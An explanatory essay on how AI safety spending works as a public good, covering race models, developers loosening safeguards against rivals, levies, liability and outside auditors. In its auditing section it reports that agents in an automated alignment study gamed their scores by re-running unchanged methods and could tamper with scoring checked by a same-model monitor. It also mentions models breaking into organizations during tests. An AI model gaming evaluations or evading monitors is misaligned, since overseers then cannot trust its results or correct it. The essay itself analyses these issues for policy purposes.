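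The leader's work can also raise its rivals' levels. If its 3 extra units come from a method that it publishes and both rivals copy in full, the levels become 12, 6 and 5. The weakest level rises by 3 and the total by 9, which is better than any way of dividing the money.

Hirshleifer also found that people's usual underpayment for a public good is less severe when the weakest effort determines the outcome and more severe when the best effort does. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed this in experiments. When the best effort counts, everyone can wait for somebody else to act. Suppose a method for controlling advanced AI would cost $3 billion to find and would be worth $2 billion to each of three developers. None of them would pay for it alone, but a single developer with all three stakes would, because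 the method would be worth $6 billion to it.

When everyone's safety depends on the weakest effort, participants can't rely on others to make up for their own neglect, and they gain nothing by doing more than the least careful participant. Varian shows that the participant who benefits least from safety, relative to its cost, then determines how safe everyone is. Adding participants makes it more likely that one of them cares very little about safety.

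### Which dangers fit which case

Finding an alignment method is close to the best-effort case, because only one group has to find it and everybody else can copy it. But a method that works on one developer's models may not work on another's. It also protects nobody from a developer that doesn't use it, so protection may depend on the developer that makes the weakest effort.

Preventing misuse is closer to the weakest-effort case, since attackers can choose the least protected model. Safety varies widely between developers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave nine companies overall safety grades from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. But a poorly protected model only matters if it is capable enough for the attack, so until rivals catch up, the leading developer's safeguards may determine how well the most demanding attacks are prevented.

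Total reliability across ordinary businesses is mostly the sum of the improvements made in each one. A better medical product, for example, prevents harm to patients but doesn't help a travel agency's customers. A large developer can still be the right place for safety money, because one improvement to its model may reach thousands of businesses.

Loss of control over an AI system is the most disputed case. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that if one model has a 1% chance of causing loss of control, two such models could double the chance. On this view, the risks add up, so every developer's safety matters. Someone who expects the best-controlled AI to protect the world from the others would instead want the safety money to go to the leading developer.

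### What the developers can do that others can't

Developers can study a model before anyone else has it, and they have the computing power to repeat expensive experiments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that some of their knowledge would be hard to convey to outsiders even if the law required them to share it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the law can oversee a small number of firms without a large expansion of the state. That is a reason to leave safety work with a few developers only if somebody actually oversees them.

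The best recent evidence on what a developer's safety money can achieve is Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for ways to correct faults in other models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to work on, including deception, leaking private information and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault they chose a small open-weight model to correct, and the work went as follows:

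1. Four agents surveyed the published research on the fault.
2. Five other agents each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that copied a stronger model or used test data.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five safety tests and disqualified the method if the model's general abilities had clearly fallen.
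6. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the model's original result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the tests so that a method had to improve the result on every test to score above zero. The agents found methods that worked for all ten faults. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The leading methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

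Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven faults the ideas covered, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods were all truly worth 50 points and each score had a typical random error of 5, the highest score would be about 63.

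The study is weaker evidence for concentrating safety money in a few developers than it seems. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the chips for training. Anthropic has released the software, and the small models are open to everyone. A university could therefore do this work if it could buy access to a strong model.

A second experiment did require Anthropic's permission, because it used an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of the company's alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on this version for about 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, using about 2,400 training examples. But the score covers only the same ten faults, and Chen and colleagues warn that it doesn't measure overall alignment. They also expect harder faults to take much longer to study, because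 some may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

### How a race can use up the gains

A developer can use a safety improvement to make its AI less dangerous or to release more AI. Suppose it accepts a 1% annual chance that its agents cause a serious accident, and a new monitor halves the danger from each agent. It could keep the same number of agents and lower the chance to about 0.5%, or double the number and stay at about 1%. If it doubled the number, customers would gain from the extra agents, but third parties would be no safer. They would be worse off if rivals then rushed to catch up.

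Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends, shows why competition favours haste. Each developer has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The developer with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the chance that it avoids disaster.

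Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5 and its rival 1.2. Both know this, and each cares only about winning without a disaster. If both choose full safety, the leader wins by 0.5 to 0.2 and there is no disaster. But the rival could then cut its safety level to 0.6 and win by 0.6 to 0.5. To be certain of winning, the leader has to keep its score at 1.2, the most the rival could reach with no safety. It therefore cuts its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

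The leader's safety level equals its lead. If a new method halved the capability lost for each unit of safety, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6, so safety research helps. But some safety methods also make models more useful. If the rival copied such a method and narrowed the lead to 0.1, the chance of disaster would rise to 90%. Publishing safety work can therefore reduce safety when it helps rivals catch up. People may behave similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study of two-player races, links unsafe choices to being behind.

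More recent models differ on how much safety progress helps. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms risk disaster only when the more capable one gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. Faster safety progress makes it easier for the firms to hold back together, because they give up less by doing so. But both firms racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can develop capabilities, because neither gains by slowing down alone if it expects the other to race.

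In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares a larger safety budget with a slower pace. In his main scenario, three developers race through a critical period of AI progress in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all of them raised the share of computing they use for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance would fall to 53.6%. If a common rule limited how much computing they use to make AI more capable, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%.

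These figures illustrate a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's worked example. He assumed that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing and that the other half grows only with the square root of the computing used. Five times as much computing then produces only about 1.6 times as much learning, so these assumptions make a larger safety budget look weak. The comparison would be closer if safety research gave better returns.

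Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains when a larger safety budget reduces risk. A larger budget does this if the developer shares the concerns of the people who want safety but is in a hurry, because it will then choose whatever reduces risk most for the money. A larger budget can also reduce risk if the developer doesn't share those concerns but well-informed employees can bargain for changes up to a certain cost, because they will ask for the most effective ones.

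A larger budget may achieve much less if the developer spends it to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. For example, a developer might publish a long report that reassures legislators and skip a monitor that would prevent more accidents but is hard to explain. Redwood expects both kinds of situation to occur. Critics who demand more safety spending therefore also need to ask for particular measures that work.

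### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards when a rival has weaker ones. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI set the most detailed conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, it had to confirm that a rival had released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

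The reasoning works if only the weakest effort counts. In the earlier example, the developer at level 9 could drop to just above 2 and the weakest level would still be 2. But the sum would fall from 14 to about 7, and that developer's users would be in more danger, because the harm from bad medical advice and other accidents depends on how many people use each model.

Even for misuse, Williams and colleagues think the conditions may not hold. Attackers might not know about the rival's model or might find it hard to use, and they could do more harm by combining two models than with either alone. Developers also know too little about each other's safeguards to compare them reliably. And small increases in risk add up across developers. If ten developers each added 0.1 percentage points to a yearly risk, together they would add one percentage point.

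Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own.

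The race model predicts this behaviour, because a developer with a small lead can't put much into safety. Anthropic's change is also easier to defend if one developer's restraint achieves little on its own. In Gan's model, when one developer slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. But the change weakens the argument that the public should leave safety money with the leading developer because that developer will stop when its safeguards fail.

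### Publishing results and getting rivals to use them

Safety money held by a few developers benefits other people most when the developers publish their results, rivals adopt them, outsiders can check the work, people who are harmed can recover their losses, and the developers don't use the gains to move faster.

As of late 2026, developers are fairly good at publishing safety methods that any developer could use, as Anthropic did when it released its automated-research software. They are poor at publishing findings that would embarrass them, such as evidence that their products harm children, and they have good reasons to keep some security work secret.

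*Position* (2025) proposes legally requiring developers to release a small, open "analog" model with each frontier model, so that outsiders can use it to find faults and develop remedies. It estimates that this would take one extra training run. Researchers may not learn much about a large model by studying a small one. The methods in Anthropic's study did work on models up to 4.7 times as large, but the difference in size between an analog and a frontier model could be far greater. An analog could also acquire some of the frontier model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, so each one would need testing before release.

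Adoption is much weaker, judging by the Future of Life Institute's grades. The grades cover general safety practice, including policies and transparency, so they don't show which published methods each company uses. But companies with such poor overall grades are unlikely to be copying most of the leaders' safety work.

A common legal minimum would do more than voluntary copying to raise safety standards at the weakest developers. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia committed to safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, but Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties. Two of the three companies with failing grades, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, didn't sign it. Some critics of regulation warn that a legal minimum could protect established companies from new competitors. Applying it only to models with dangerous abilities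 would reduce that problem, since most small companies don't train such models.

### Letting outsiders check

Developers can't reliably check themselves. After its models broke into real organizations during tests, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed such severe misalignment. In the automated-research study, agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by re-running an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. The monitor that looked for cheating was the same model as the agents. Chen and colleagues concede that an agent that cheated more aggressively could tamper with the scoring.

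Outside checks are improving but still depend on the companies' permission. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and that OpenAI promised the same. These evaluators could see unreleased models and talk to the people who train them. This would also help companies trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh found that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

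Evaluators who spend all their time inside a company may come to share its views, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from telling the public what they find. They would be more independent if someone other than the company paid them and they had a legal right to report serious dangers to a regulator. Developers would reasonably want to keep trade secrets out of those reports.

Researchers outside the companies need different protection, such as a legal safe harbour against lawsuits and account closures for good-faith testing. The main objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Requiring researchers to register their projects would help, but it would favour people at well-known universities, so the rules would need to give others a way to qualify. Tests that involve weapons would still need tighter limits.

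Funding is a separate problem, which a levy on frontier developers could help to solve. A 1% levy on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised $163 million, more than four times the UK's entire Alignment Project fund. An independent body could spend the money on research into harms that developers have little reason to study, such as the loss of writing skills.

However, a developer might respond to the levy by cutting its own safety work. If it cut alignment research that only it could do, the levy would fund work elsewhere but lower the best effort. Basing the levy on revenue instead of safety spending would at least avoid penalizing developers that spend more on safety. The levy would also have to start small, since neglected fields have few researchers.

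### Paying for harm

People harmed by AI often can't yet recover their losses, because courts have settled few of the legal questions and many contracts limit what users can claim. Lack of money is rarely the obstacle. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers would be unable to pay for the harm they cause, although nobody could pay for the largest catastrophes.

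If developers had to pay for everything, downstream firms would have less reason to check their own products. Where protection depends on the least careful party, Varian recommends that courts set a standard of due care and charge whoever falls below it. That standard is hard to set for a technology that changes every few months. Published results would help, because a court could ask why a developer had ignored a cheap method that its rivals used.

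Such a rule would also make it riskier for a developer to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's weaker ones. Williams and colleagues note that a developer which once guarded against a danger would struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen the harm.

### Keeping the gains from going into speed

This condition is the furthest from being met. Developers sometimes slow down, as OpenAI did when it paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, but each decides for itself when to resume. The White House Accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Several companies say they would support a pause, but the Future of Life Institute points out that they would stop only if competitors in other countries stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

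A common limit on the computing used to make AI more capable would address the problem directly. But governments would have to measure how developers use their computers, and a limit that covered only American companies might let Chinese ones catch up. Any such limit would also delay useful products. Gan's comparison leaves out customers' losses from the delay and most of the public's losses in a catastrophe, so it can't show what pace would be best for society.

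Developers could instead agree to give away part of any enormous profits, an arrangement known as a windfall clause. This would narrow the gap in payoff between winning and losing. If each developer in the earlier race valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader could raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.6 without tempting the rival to overtake it. But developers would have to trust each other to hand over the money years later, and recent changes to their pause pledges give them little reason for that trust.
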